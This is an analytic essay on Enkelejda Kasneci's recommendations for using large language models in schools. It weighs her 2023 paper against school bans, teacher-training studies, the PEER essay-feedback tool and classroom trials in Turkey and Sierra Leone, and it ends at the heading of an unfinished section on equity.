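# Enkelejda Kasneci's recommendations for responsible use of large language models in schools: teacher competencies, curricula and guidelines

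## The 2023 paper and its case against banning ChatGPT

Enkelejda Kasneci is a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who works on technology for learning. In January 2023, two months after the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, she and 22 co-authors published *ChatGPT for Good?*, a paper on the potential benefits and risks of such programs for schools and universities. Kasneci, Sessler and colleagues concluded that large language models (LLMs), the kind of program on which ChatGPT runs, have a place in education, provided that teachers are trained, the pedagogical approach is clear, people check the output, and there are rules on matters such as privacy and fair access.

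Kasneci took a master's degree in computer science at Stuttgart and a doctorate at Tübingen, where she was professor of human-computer interaction until 2022, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Enkelejda Kasneci*. At TUM she holds the chair of Human-Centered Technologies for Learning, and much of her research uses eye tracking and virtual reality. She also directs the TUM Center for Educational Technologies with the educational psychologist Tina Seidel, a co-author of the 2023 paper. The center aims to bring together the university's scattered work on learning technology, according to TUM EdTech Center's *About Us*. Kasneci also designs tools for schools, and by February 2023 her team had built a program that uses LLMs to comment on pupils' essays. This work gives her useful experience and a stake in schools adopting some of this technology.

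An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, adds one of the likelier ones and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Kasneci and colleagues call this loop "auto-regressive". The probabilities come from training on very large amounts of text. The model predicts tokens that the text already contains, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers when a prediction is off. Nothing in the generation loop checks sentences against the facts. True statements are often likely because people write them down frequently, but on an obscure question an invented date or book title can be as likely as the real one, and the wording sounds just as confident. Further training and web search reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. In 2026, New York City Public Schools still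 warned families in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that these systems can produce inaccurate or biased information.

### New York's block and Kasneci's answer

New York also prompted the argument about bans. In early January 2023 the city's education department confirmed that it had blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks, according to Chalkbeat, a news outlet covering US schools. Schools could ask for access to study the technology, and pupils could still open the site on their own phones or at home. Los Angeles had banned the chatbot the month before. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

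Kasneci responded to the ban in a TUM interview of 7 February, *ChatGPT can lead to greater equity in education* (2023), calling it "the wrong way" and "the easy way out". She argued that the tools will get better and "there is no going back", so people have to learn to use them constructively. She said they can also help people with a disability to write, give children feedback fitted to their weaknesses, serve as a study partner before exams and reduce teachers' marking. Worries about cheating reminded her of the early years of Wikipedia, when people expected pupils to copy most of their homework from the internet. She recommends teaching children, from elementary school on, to check what they find against other sources. She added that if a program can write the answers to an exam, the problem lies partly in the exam.

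The 23 authors wrote that LLMs are "here to stay" despite bans, and that curricula that encourage creative and evidence-based use would be the long-run answer to machine-written homework. Kasneci went further in the interview, speaking as "we", and called New York's decision wrong, which she and her co-authors did not do in the paper.

"ChatGPT for Good?" also gets the reasons for the block somewhat wrong. It attributes the block to the difficulty of telling machine-written text from human text. The department's spokesperson instead cited harm to learning and the safety and accuracy of the content, and said that the tool "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". This is very close to a risk listed in the paper, which warns that effortless answers could damage those two skills. So the department and its critics in Munich largely agreed about the danger, but disagreed about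 whether a school deals with it better by keeping the tool out or by teaching with it. The comparison with Wikipedia does little to settle that, because a teacher can find the encyclopedia article a pupil copied, whereas a chatbot writes a new text to fit the assignment.

### Does "here to stay" settle anything?

The weakest part of the case against a ban is the argument that ChatGPT is here to stay. David Banks, then the city's schools chancellor, later explained that ChatGPT had gone onto the same list of restricted sites as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox. Those sites have lasted too, and nobody treats that as a reason to use Roblox in lessons. But pupils will encounter chatbots whatever their school decides, and a block on the school network doesn't stop them using one for homework elsewhere. That is a good reason to teach pupils *about* LLMs, but teaching them *with* LLMs needs a different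 argument, that the benefits are real and that schools can manage the risks.

Asked in the interview what schools needed, Kasneci said that researchers must deliver more robust conclusions about how the models affect learning and "when they will be ready for use". This concession fits poorly with the rest of the interview, including her advice that teachers try the tools out with their students in the meantime. Someone who accepts her account of the missing evidence could just as well conclude that pupils should wait while researchers run trials. The interview does not discuss a temporary pause of this kind, which differs from a permanent ban.

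New York has since tried both courses. In May 2023, Banks wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential, though he maintained that the "initial caution was justified". In September 2026, the NYC Mayor's Office announced in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from nursery classes through 8th grade, nearly 600,000 children. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the technology industry wants people to believe that AI-powered early education is "not only inevitable, but necessary", and that the city disagrees. Later the same day, Los Angeles suspended generative AI on its devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

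The claim that there was "no going back" turned out to be right about the technology but wrong about school policy. Neither reversal provides much evidence about learning, however, because neither Banks nor Mamdani cited measured effects on pupils. Banks wrote after talking with industry leaders and the city's educators. Mills Rodrigo recounts that the 2026 moratorium came after parents had rejected a looser draft.

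New York's new policy makes exceptions for multilingual learners, career programmes and assistive technology used by pupils with disabilities, the group for whom Kasneci's claim of a benefit is most concrete. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI. All high-school students can take two 45-minute modules a year on what AI is and where it goes wrong. Up to 50,000 of them can join pilots with vetted tools under a trained teacher's direct supervision, and the city caps one of these tools, the reading and writing program Quill, at 15 minutes a week. Trained teachers, vetted tools and a defined purpose are much what Kasneci and colleagues asked for in 2023, but New York has kept them for older pupils, with a few exceptions. Kasneci's own advice had also become more cautious by then. In a magazine interview summarised in TUM EdTech Center's *Between Hype and Reality* (2026), she recommended that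 learners build basic skills before they turn to AI.

### How the paper is built

Thirteen of the 23 authors worked at TUM, nine at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich and one, Gjergji Kasneci, at Tübingen. Their fields ranged from computer and data science to education and the social sciences. They posted the preprint on 30 January 2023, less than a month after news of the New York block. *ChatGPT for Good?* appeared in the April volume of the journal *Learning and Individual Differences*. All 23 signed the recommendations, but according to the journal's authorship statement, only Enkelejda and Gjergji Kasneci were responsible for the concept and first draft, while the other 21 reviewed and edited.

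The paper begins with opportunities, grouped by age for learners and by task for teachers. It then reviews earlier studies, lists twelve risks with proposed measures for each, and ends with short passages on user interfaces and unequal access.

The preprint is labelled a "position paper" and the journal version a "commentary", but their recommendations hardly differ. The twelve risks appear in the same order, and the measures match almost word for word. For the journal version, Kasneci and colleagues cut a long survey of individual models and added a short passage headed "Unknown unknowns". There they concede that customising models, correcting bias in particular uses and handling ethical and copyright questions all still need research, and they say outright that LLMs cannot replace the teacher. The added passage makes the journal version a little more careful, but they did not withdraw or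 weaken any measure.

The table condenses the twelve risks. The paper describes most measures without naming anyone to carry them out (for instance, "regular monitoring and evaluation"), so the last column is an inference about who could.

| Risk | Main measures proposed | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Ask authors before training on their texts; respect licences; inform users | Developers, schools |
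| Bias | Train on diverse data; test on different groups; show educators how to spot bias | Developers, schools |
| Learners' over-reliance | Use models to explore ideas; check answers in other sources; keep problem-solving in the curriculum | Teachers, governments |
| Teachers' over-reliance | Treat the model as a supplement; keep training; monitor classroom use | Teachers, schools |
| Lack of expertise | Offer training, guidelines and open materials; help schools share experience | Schools, governments |
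| Telling pupils' text from machine text | Study detection; develop curricula that require creative use of LLMs | Developers, governments |
| Cost | Use open-source models; share computing; find partners | Schools, governments |
| Privacy | Set data policies; obtain consent; encrypt; audit | Developers, schools |
| Sustainability | Use efficient hardware and renewable energy; set governance frameworks | Developers, governments |
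| Verification | Consult several authoritative sources; have experts review output; disclose the model's limits | Developers, teachers |
| Mistaking fluent text for knowledge | Teach pupils to question and corroborate | Teachers |
| Poor adaptability | Fit output to pupils' data and the curriculum; combine teacher and model | Developers, teachers |

Developers appear in seven of the twelve rows. A school that signs up for a commercial chatbot cannot diversify the training data or ask authors for permission, so whether these risks are manageable depends heavily on companies that schools have little control over. Kasneci acknowledged this in the TUM interview, saying that providers must take data protection, bias and intellectual property very seriously. Her appeal to the companies leaves open what a school should do if they ignore it.

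Some of the measures also conflict. Kasneci and her co-authors suggest adapting a model to individual pupils by giving it data on their performance and prior knowledge, but they also warn that such data are sensitive and open to misuse. With consent and anonymised records, a school can do some of both, but more personalisation will usually mean less privacy. They also do not rank the twelve risks by likelihood or severity. A ranking would have helped a head teacher with a small budget decide where to start.

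### What kind of evidence this is

The paper is an argument by experts. Its overview of research covers work published since 2018, mostly on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and older systems. It gives no search method or inclusion criteria. Kasneci and her co-authors acknowledge that research on chatbots in education was at an early stage, with few empirical studies of effective ways to teach with them.

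Many of the studies in the overview test whether a program's output is good enough to use. Researchers had GPT-3 write quiz questions for reading exercises, explain snippets of code, and produce questions for a data science course that human experts rated favourably. The overview includes one study of ChatGPT, which tested the program's answers rather than anyone's learning and found that it scored at or near the pass mark of the US medical licensing exam.

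The more direct evidence of help for learners and teachers comes from specialised feedback software. In an experiment by Sailer and colleagues, trainee teachers practised diagnosing pupils' learning difficulties. Those who received feedback adapted to their answers justified their diagnoses better than those who received fixed feedback. Bernius, Krusche and Bruegge reported that automated feedback cut grading effort in large university courses by up to 85%. Sailer and Krusche are also among the paper's 23 authors, so it draws on first-hand experience. But both results concern systems that researchers built for one task, with adult students. It is a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one, that the results would carry over to a general chatbot and a class of twelve-year-olds. Tack and Piech found that two chatbots, GPT-3 and Blender, were much worse than people at helping a student.

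The case against a ban depends most on the claim that the risks are manageable, which is also the claim with the weakest evidence. Kasneci and colleagues introduce it with "We believe" and offer their measures as a possible "starting point". They report no test of whether lessons on the limits of LLMs reduce over-reliance, or whether training helps teachers catch biased output.

The paper's evidence is also dated, though this does not always count against the paper. GPT-3 is several generations behind the systems that pupils use in 2026, so its poor performance as a tutor is weak evidence of how well current systems teach. Kasneci and her co-authors expected adaptability to improve with more advanced models. Over-reliance probably gets worse as models improve, since pupils have less reason to struggle with a problem or doubt the answer when the chatbot is nearly always right.

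## What teachers should know and how they should be trained

Kasneci and colleagues count on teachers to catch what an LLM gets wrong, but they never set out in one place what a teacher has to know to do this. The requirements lie scattered over the measures for about half of the twelve risks. Together they come to five competencies. A teacher should be able to:

- judge what a model can and cannot do, including its "unexpected brittleness" (it may fail at a simple task after managing a hard one), ideally by experimenting with it;
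- recognise bias and other failures in the output;
- check facts against several authoritative sources, and show pupils how to do the same;
- protect pupils' data, which means knowing the privacy rules and how to report a problem;
- use a model to supplement teaching, by choosing the learning process that it should support and leaving the rest to people.

What teachers learn about a model's limits goes out of date fastest. Anyone who learned in 2023 that chatbots are bad at arithmetic now has the wrong idea of where they fail. The habit of checking a date in a second source is still as useful as ever.

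### An example: the history quiz

Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot for a ten-question quiz on German colonial rule in Africa. One question is when the Berlin Conference, where European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, began. The answer key gives 1878, but the conference began in 1884. The mistake looks plausible because the powers also met in Berlin in 1878, to redraw borders in the Balkans. Another question is what the railways brought to the colonies. The options are trade, jobs, faster travel and "all of the above", which the key marks as correct.

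A teacher can catch the wrong date by checking it in any textbook, but has to know the model's limits to think of checking, because the wrong answer reads as smoothly as the other nine. The railway question would pass a fact check, since a book can confirm each of the three benefits. The teacher has to be able to recognize bias to notice that the question leaves out the people whom the colonial authorities forced to build some of the lines. The teacher might change it to "Who gained from the railways, and who was harmed by them?"

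The two remaining competencies matter before and after the draft. Pasting in last term's marks with pupils' names to set the difficulty would have been a data protection problem, however good the quiz. Using the model as a supplement also means deciding whether the class needs a quiz. The teacher could also show pupils the flawed railway question and ask what is missing. Kasneci and her co-authors recommend this kind of exercise, arguing that a sensible teacher can use a model's faults to teach pupils about bias early on. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed 23 educators for *Don't Forget the Teachers*, three of whom had come across "Eurocentric" output. Two were confident that they could deal with it in class, while the third cut back on using LLMs.

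Spotting the mistakes in this example depends largely on knowing history, which is not one of the five competencies. A maths teacher covering the lesson could look up the date but might well miss the problem with the railways. The 2023 paper calls for "subject matter experts" to review output, but a course on AI will not give a teacher that expertise.

### What UNESCO's framework adds

Kasneci and her co-authors do not sort the competencies into levels, so course planners cannot tell from the paper what a beginner should learn first or how much is enough. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published a framework for teachers on 8 August 2024 that does set levels. It has 15 competencies, one for each of five dimensions at each of three levels (acquire, deepen and create), according to *UNESCO AI competence framework for teachers*, a summary by the German university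 RPTU. The table matches the dimensions with the 2023 paper.

| UNESCO dimension | Closest match in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|
| Human-centred thinking | Use models as a supplement; have people review output |
| Ethics of AI | Recognise bias; protect pupils' data |
| Foundations and applications of AI | Know a model's limits |
| AI pedagogy | Choose the learning process that a model should support |
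| AI for professional development | No competency; the authors mention it only as an opportunity |

UNESCO's levels show teachers how to build on their existing skills. With the quiz, "acquire" might correspond roughly to finding the wrong date, "deepen" to building a lesson around the railway question, and "create" to helping develop a better quiz tool. The 2023 paper is more detailed. UNESCO's scheme has no separate dimension for checking facts, whereas Kasneci and her co-authors discuss it under several risks and explain that it is necessary because fluent text may not have been verified by anyone. Their list is more useful to a teacher who needs immediate guidance, while UNESCO's scheme better suits a ministry designing a three-year programme.

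Both leave some room for disagreement about what a competent teacher is. Ober, Tenison and colleagues (2026), in *AI Competencies for Teaching*, compared UNESCO's framework with several others and proposed six domains: knowledge about AI, AI technologies, pedagogical integration, ethical awareness, professional judgement and openness to continuous learning. They work for ETS, a US testing organisation that has an interest in competencies it can assess. Still, they state explicitly that competence includes deciding when *not* to use AI, a point the 2023 paper barely touches. A teacher who writes the colonialism quiz by hand because the topic is delicate may be showing excellent judgement, but a training programme that measures success in hours of AI use would count this as a failure.

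### How the training should work

Kasneci and her co-authors propose that schools and governments first assess what teachers and pupils need, then offer case-based guidance, training that meets demand, and open materials such as tutorials and examples of use. Teachers who already work with LLMs should share their experience in professional learning communities, with incentives for doing so and for developing new teaching strategies. How the models are used should be reviewed regularly.

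A needs assessment can change what a course contains, and forsa's *KI-Regelwerke für die Schule* (2026) could serve as one. It is a representative survey of 1,054 teachers at German general schools, conducted for the foundation Deutsche Telekom Stiftung. Half felt confident about using AI within the rules to prepare lessons, but only 30% felt confident about data protection and 16% about exams. Another general introduction to writing prompts would therefore miss the larger gaps. Case-based guidance suits these topics well, since teachers can act more easily on an answer to "may I paste this essay into a chatbot if I remove the name?" than on a paragraph of privacy law.

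The incentives are the vaguest item, because the 2023 paper mentions them several times without specifying whether they mean money, time or recognition. Its evidence on teachers comes mainly from attitude surveys, including a pilot study in which European teachers were keen to bring AI into school but had few AI skills. This evidence supports the need for training but offers little guidance on which training works.

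The 2023 recommendations listed "ongoing training" as only one of several measures, but by 2026 Kasneci was giving it priority. In an interview that year with the education magazine *didacta*, she said the main challenge for teachers is continuous professional development rather than a complete redesign of teacher education, according to the TUM EdTech Center. She argued that AI changes too fast for one-off university training to last, so teachers need permanent structures in which they can learn, experiment and reflect.

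The age of the profession also supports her case. Respondents to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Deutsches Schulbarometer* (2026), a representative survey of 1,547 teachers and school heads, were 53 years old on average. Most of them left university long before ChatGPT, and a new degree course would take decades to reach the whole profession. Universities still need to change their courses, because a trainee who starts now may teach until the 2060s, and checking sources, spotting bias and protecting data are skills that stay useful long enough to belong in a degree.

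Kasneci also wants teachers to help design the tools, so that their practical experience shapes what developers build. In 2023, she and her co-authors mostly saw teachers as people who give a system feedback and data about their curriculum. Her own group would benefit from teachers' help, since it develops the essay-feedback application PEER and SARAkids, a reading assistant that follows children's eye movements, but people without that stake also support the idea. Some of the educators interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said that they would rather contribute to a tool than spend their time vetting finished ones. Ober and colleagues list as an open question whether teachers should be critical decision-makers about AI or co-developers of it. It seems reasonable to expect every teacher to be a critical decision-maker and a few volunteers to be co-developers, provided that the volunteers include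 some sceptics.

### Does training change what teachers do?

Many German teachers have started using AI without waiting for training. In November and December 2025, 52% of the teachers surveyed by the Robert Bosch Stiftung used AI for work at least several times a month, up from 32% a year earlier. The share who had not used it in the past twelve months fell from 31% to 10%. The share who felt confident grew more slowly, from 38% to 48%, and 52% said they needed training. Confidence varied widely by type of school, from 58% of teachers at vocational schools to 35% at special-needs schools.

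Among teachers who use AI, 64% create exercises with it, 58% plan lessons and 36% write test questions, so the history quiz is fairly typical. Only 8% use it to give pupils feedback, one of the uses Kasneci has promoted most, and 29% let pupils use AI in lessons. Autenrieth and Schluchter (2026), in *KI als Privileg der Lehrkräfte?*, found a similar imbalance among 381 teachers in the state of Baden-Württemberg: 64% used AI in their teaching, while 57% did not let their pupils use it at all. Most teachers are practising on their own materials, where they can check the output before anyone else sees it. That is probably a good place to start, but it gives them little practice in teaching pupils how to check AI output.

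*Teacher training in the age of AI* (Lademann, Henze and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct German evidence on training. The researchers used questionnaires before and after a four-week online course to evaluate it. The course was run by fobizz, a training platform that also offers its own AI assistant. Participants attended a webinar, worked through a module on ChatGPT and the fobizz tools, chose further units on subjects such as ethics or data protection, and designed a lesson with AI support.

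On a test of AI literacy, 291 teachers improved from an average of 13.15 to 15.13 correct answers out of 30. This is a small effect (0.37 standard deviations), and they still got about half the questions wrong. The self-ratings of 436 teachers rose far more. On a scale from 0 to 3, average agreement with "I feel well-prepared to integrate AI technologies into my teaching" rose from 1.03 to 2.28 (1.65 standard deviations), and agreement with a statement about using AI to create lessons and materials rose from 1.27 to 2.35.

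The course raised participants' confidence and reported use a lot, but their measured knowledge only a little. This combination is worrying for Kasneci's programme, because a teacher who feels ready but knows only slightly more may check less. Lademann and her colleagues partly defend the course by pointing out that the test covers topics, such as predictive policing, that have little to do with teaching, so it may have missed some of what participants learned. They also found that agreement with the statement that AI in schools is more of a threat than an opportunity rose slightly, from 0.98 to 1.37, which could mean that some participants had become more critical.

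Even the small gain is hard to attribute to the course. The study had no control group, and taking the same test twice can raise scores by itself. The participants had volunteered, and the analysis left out anyone who did not complete both questionnaires. The course itself also accounts for part of the higher use, since it required everyone to plan a lesson with AI and the second questionnaire came immediately afterwards. Nobody observed a classroom or gave the teachers a flawed quiz to correct. An inexpensive trial could randomly assign teachers to a course and count how many planted errors they found, right away and six months later. This would test whether the course improves teachers' ability to find errors, which the 2023 paper relies on.

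### The extra work

Many teachers would object that this checking takes more time than the chatbot saves. Harvey and colleagues interviewed 23 educators between November 2023 and February 2024, and 17 of them brought up, without being asked, the time they felt obliged to spend researching LLM tools. One said that polishing ChatGPT's text sometimes "ends up being more work than just writing it". The sample is small and not representative, but 14 of the 23 had a positive opinion of LLMs, so the complaints did not come mainly from people who dislike the technology. Neither the educators nor the six providers of educational software in the study had a remedy for the workload.

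However, 69% of the teachers surveyed by forsa agreed that AI makes lesson preparation easier, rising to 85% among those who use it at least several times a month. These figures reflect teachers' impressions, and nobody measured the hours. The German surveys also don't report how carefully teachers check the output, though checking can use up the time saved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the history teacher needs 30 minutes to write the quiz by hand. The chatbot drafts it in one minute, checking the ten questions takes two minutes each, and fixing the two bad ones takes another ten minutes. The total is 31 minutes, so the teacher saves no time. A colleague who skips the checks finishes in one minute and would sincerely report that AI makes preparation much easier.

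Better models will reduce the ten minutes of repair, but they will have less effect on the twenty minutes of checking, because the teacher does not know in advance which question is wrong. Open materials and learning communities, two of the measures from 2023, would let several teachers share one checked quiz, but they could share a quiz written without a model just as easily.

The dedicated educational tools Kasneci calls for are a better answer. A tool that takes its questions from an approved textbook and shows the passage behind each answer could cut checking to a few seconds per question. It would also address a complaint from educators in the interviews, who found that LLM tools could not draw on the curricula they teach from. Harvey and her co-authors add that regulators should review tools centrally, so that each teacher doesn't have to vet them alone. Neither measure would help much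 with the railway question, since a textbook can be one-sided too.

Teachers also need time for the training. In the forsa survey, 78% of teachers agreed that they could not study the rules on AI alongside their regular duties, and only 18% felt well informed about the rules on their own AI training and on building pupils' AI skills. Continuous training and co-design would take many more hours than reading the rules. Kasneci and her co-authors proposed incentives in 2023 but no reduction in teaching hours. Without that reduction, the teachers who take part will mostly be those keen enough to do it in their free time, much like the volunteers in the fobizz course.

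## When pupils should use AI and who checks the results

A teacher who struggles to find time to check one quiz cannot also check what a chatbot tells each of 25 pupils, so it matters a lot when pupils use AI and what they ask it to do.

In 2023, Kasneci and colleagues wanted pupils to use LLMs to generate hypotheses and explore different perspectives, not just to get answers. They wanted pupils to check the facts and teachers to review the output. They did not say when in the learning process pupils should use AI. If anything, their examples suggest early use, since hypotheses belong at the start of a piece of work and the benefits they listed for university students include outlines that help organise a topic.

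By 2026 Kasneci wanted pupils to use AI only after learning the basics, and then for feedback, comparison, explanation and revision, according to the TUM EdTech Center's summary of her *didacta* interview. Having a model write an outline before the pupil has thought about the topic would now count as a shortcut.

### Three different failures

Kasneci warns that badly designed or badly timed AI can lead to cognitive offloading, skill skipping and deskilling. A pupil who is learning to write discussion essays is offloading if they ask a chatbot for arguments before understanding the question, because they leave the thinking in that task to the tool. If they do the same with every essay, they never learn to find arguments, which is skill skipping. Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already has. For example, an older pupil who used to write good conclusions might let a chatbot write them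 for a year and then struggle with one in an exam.

Learning a skill before using AI for it protects against skill skipping almost by definition. It does much less against deskilling, the loss of a skill already learned, for which the obvious remedy is regular practice without AI. Offloading is sometimes harmless, as when a pupil who spells well lets a program find typos. Kasneci objects only to pupils handing over the thinking before they understand the material.

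It is also unclear how long "first" lasts, since nobody finishes learning to write essays at a particular age. It could mean that pupils need years of practice before they get any feedback from AI, or only that they need to write a draft before they ask. TUM offers PEER, the feedback tool built by Kasneci's group, to writers from elementary school to university, so the group's own practice follows the second reading.

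### An essay with PEER

Suppose a 14-year-old has to discuss whether school should start later in the morning. The pupil writes a draft without help, then enters the topic, essay type, school year and school type on PEER's website, and pastes in the text or uploads a photo of it. The program sends the essay to an LLM with an instruction to analyse it and respond like a teacher, as Seßler, Xiang and colleagues explain in *PEER* (2023). It does this with two different instructions and shows both sets of comments, and the pupil can mark the more useful one. The program rates the instructions with the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players. An instruction gains points when the pupil prefers its comments, and is then more likely to be used for later essays. The pupil revises the draft and can ask for new comments as often as they like.

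PEER comments on the essay and leaves the writing to the pupil, which rules out the most obvious kind of offloading. But it cannot detect who wrote the draft, so a pupil could paste in an essay from a chatbot. The ranking also favours comments that users like, which are not necessarily the ones they learn most from. Teachers who tried an early version praised its respectful tone but found some comments too general, such as the advice to "use more adjectives".

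Seßler and colleagues advise users to examine the feedback carefully and adopt only the criticisms that apply. At home, that user is a pupil who asked for help because they could not yet judge the essay. The 2023 paper gave this job to teachers, but they have little time for it. A teacher of German with three classes of 25, four tests a year and a practice essay before each test already corrects about 600 essays, as Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Can AI grade your essays?*

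For that study, 37 teachers rated 20 stories by pupils in Years 7 and 8 on ten criteria, using a scale from 1 to 6. Five LLMs then rated every story ten times. OpenAI's o1 came closest to the teachers, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between its overall ratings and theirs, where 1 would mean that both put the stories in exactly the same order. It rated more generously, averaging 4.41 against the teachers' 3.65. Agreement was strong on spelling (0.81), moderate on the main part of the story (0.47) and close to zero on the introduction (0.13). The weaker agreement on the main part matters because that part weighed heavily in the teachers' overall judgement. Newer models may well do better, but in 2024 teachers could have relied on these ratings more for spelling than for content.

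Kasneci's group nevertheless used o1 to judge whether PEER works. *Democratizing Writing Support with AI* (Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci, 2026) analysed 23,650 texts that users submitted over a year. Only 15.5% of users' texts went through more than one round of feedback. Among the 2,800 texts that users revised, the overall score rose by an average of 0.067 points, from about 3.7. The score went up for 19%, stayed the same for 67% and went down for 13%.

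Conclusions improved most, by 0.138 points, and this gain is fairly believable because o1 ranks conclusions much as teachers do (0.71). The 0.049-point gain for introductions is weak evidence of improvement because o1 agreed poorly with teachers on introductions. The teachers in the rating study also judged only stories, while PEER's users mostly submitted discussions and reports.

The weakest drafts gained the most, 0.39 points, while the strongest lost slightly. Bühler and colleagues conclude that weaker writers benefit most from the feedback. Part of this pattern is probably regression to the mean. A draft that gets an unluckily low score at first tends to score higher the second time, even if it is no better. The study had no control group, so the size of this effect is unknown.

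Bühler and her co-authors cite firmer evidence from a randomised trial by Meyer and colleagues, in which 459 German tenth-graders revised their texts somewhat better with feedback from GPT-3.5 than with none (by 0.19 standard deviations). But feedback only helps pupils who act on it. In another study Bühler's team cites, 48% of 14,236 secondary pupils changed nothing in their texts after AI feedback, although they were instructed to revise.

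### When a chatbot gives away the answer

PEER's results cannot show what happens to pupils' skills once the AI is gone. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each 90-minute maths session, a teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already covered and solved examples on the board. The pupils then practised, and afterwards took an exam without aids.

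Only the practice differed between classes. Some pupils had just their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, and a third group had GPT Tutor. Both tools ran on GPT-4, but GPT Tutor was instructed to give hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes.

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with the textbook alone, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, however, the pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group. Those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

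In the first version of their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and her co-authors conclude that the measured harm to learning came mainly from pupils using the tool as a "crutch", a form of cognitive offloading. They do not consider the chatbot's wrong answers the main cause, although GPT Base solved only 51% of the practice problems correctly when asked "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common message. More accurate models would not remove this reliance, and could make it more tempting.

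The researchers compared tool designs and did not vary the order of teaching and AI use. In every class, the teacher reviewed the material before pupils used any AI, and this did not protect the pupils with GPT Base. Kasneci could reply that pupils have not mastered a skill just because a teacher has reviewed it on the board, and the textbook group's score of only 28% on the practice problems supports this. But many pupils are in the same position when they start their homework, so "learn first" has to require much more than a teacher's explanation.

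Supervision did not prevent the harm either. A teacher and another member of staff were in the room to make sure that pupils opened no other programs, but pupils could still ask the AI for the answer. Pupils with GPT Base did not think that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed that they had done better in the exam. Having staff in the room is therefore weak oversight unless they also check what pupils ask for and what they can do without help.

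### From "try out these tools!" to dedicated tools

The Turkish results support the biggest change in Kasneci's advice. In the TUM interview of February 2023, she told teachers to "try out these tools!", as long as they kept a critical perspective. In 2026 she wants schools to move from unstructured use of public chatbots to dedicated educational tools that meet pedagogical, didactic and psychological standards. The change was partial, since her group launched PEER in the same month as the interview.

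A dedicated tool does not need a special model. PEER added instructions to GPT-3, and GPT Tutor added longer ones to GPT-4. In Turkey, GPT Tutor's instructions removed nearly all of the harm but produced no gain over a textbook.

Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) would not consider good instructions enough. In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, they object that "responsible use presupposes responsible development", so schools cannot make an unsuitable system responsible by using it carefully. A good tutoring system, they argue, keeps a learner model, a running estimate of what the pupil has mastered and where they go wrong. A general LLM keeps no such record and responds to the text it is given, though its replies may suggest that it has information about the pupil that it lacks.

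They tested part of this claim by having programs predict whether a pupil would get the next question right, using about 450,000 answers from an American maths platform. The score is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. A small network built to track pupils' knowledge scored 0.83. Llama 3 8B, a general LLM, scored 0.69, or 0.77 after extra training on the platform's data.

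This is good evidence against using that LLM as a learner model, but weak evidence about LLMs in general. Hooshyar and colleagues tested one small model and gave it the number of each quiz and the name of the skill, but not the question text, where a language model should have an advantage. Even the specialised network made 41% of its updates in the wrong direction, for instance by lowering its estimate of a skill after a correct answer. The rate was 50% for the untrained LLM.

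Still, a better model does not automatically improve learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning effects between model versions. Keeping track of the learner does seem to help. In a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, an algorithm chose each pupil's next problem based on their earlier performance and their exchanges with an AI tutor. They scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam than pupils who worked through a fixed sequence, according to the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*.

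Kasneci's call for dedicated tools addresses the objection in principle, because it makes developers responsible for whether a tool suits learning. PEER addresses it only in part. Its developers do not store lasting user identities, which is good for privacy, but the program therefore cannot detect whether a pupil made the same mistake last week. Kasneci also does not explain in her 2026 advice how a school can tell a dedicated tool from a public chatbot with an educational label.

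### Lessons led by a teacher

A trial in Sierra Leone came closer to combining a tool designed for learning with a teacher in charge, as Kasneci recommends. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's chatbot Gemini, in about half of their maths lessons. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the objectives, pupils worked through the content in pairs with Gemini, the class discussed it, and the teacher summed up. Guiding questions appeared in 76% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2%.

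Pupils in these classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than pupils in the other classes, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could be much smaller or larger (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488). Google has an interest in the result, but an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Pupils also seem to have learned to use the tool better. Requests for solutions fell from 25% of their questions in the first week to 10% in the last, as Ghahramani (2026) writes in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*.

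Google and its partner tested the tool, the lesson plan and the pair work as one package, so the contribution of the teacher's guidance remains unknown. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training alone cannot explain the result. The result does not fit well with the learn-first order, because pupils worked on the day's content with AI right after hearing the objectives, before the class discussion meant to consolidate it, and still learned more than the other group. Pupils may not need to wait until the end to use AI if the tool asks them questions and a teacher follows up.

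Neither trial compared pupils who used AI from the start with pupils who used it only after making their own attempt. To test the order, researchers would have to give both groups the same tool and then examine everyone without AI. Until someone does this, learning first is a sensible precaution, but the evidence that the problem exists is more direct than the evidence that learning first solves it.

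### Greater equity or a new divide?

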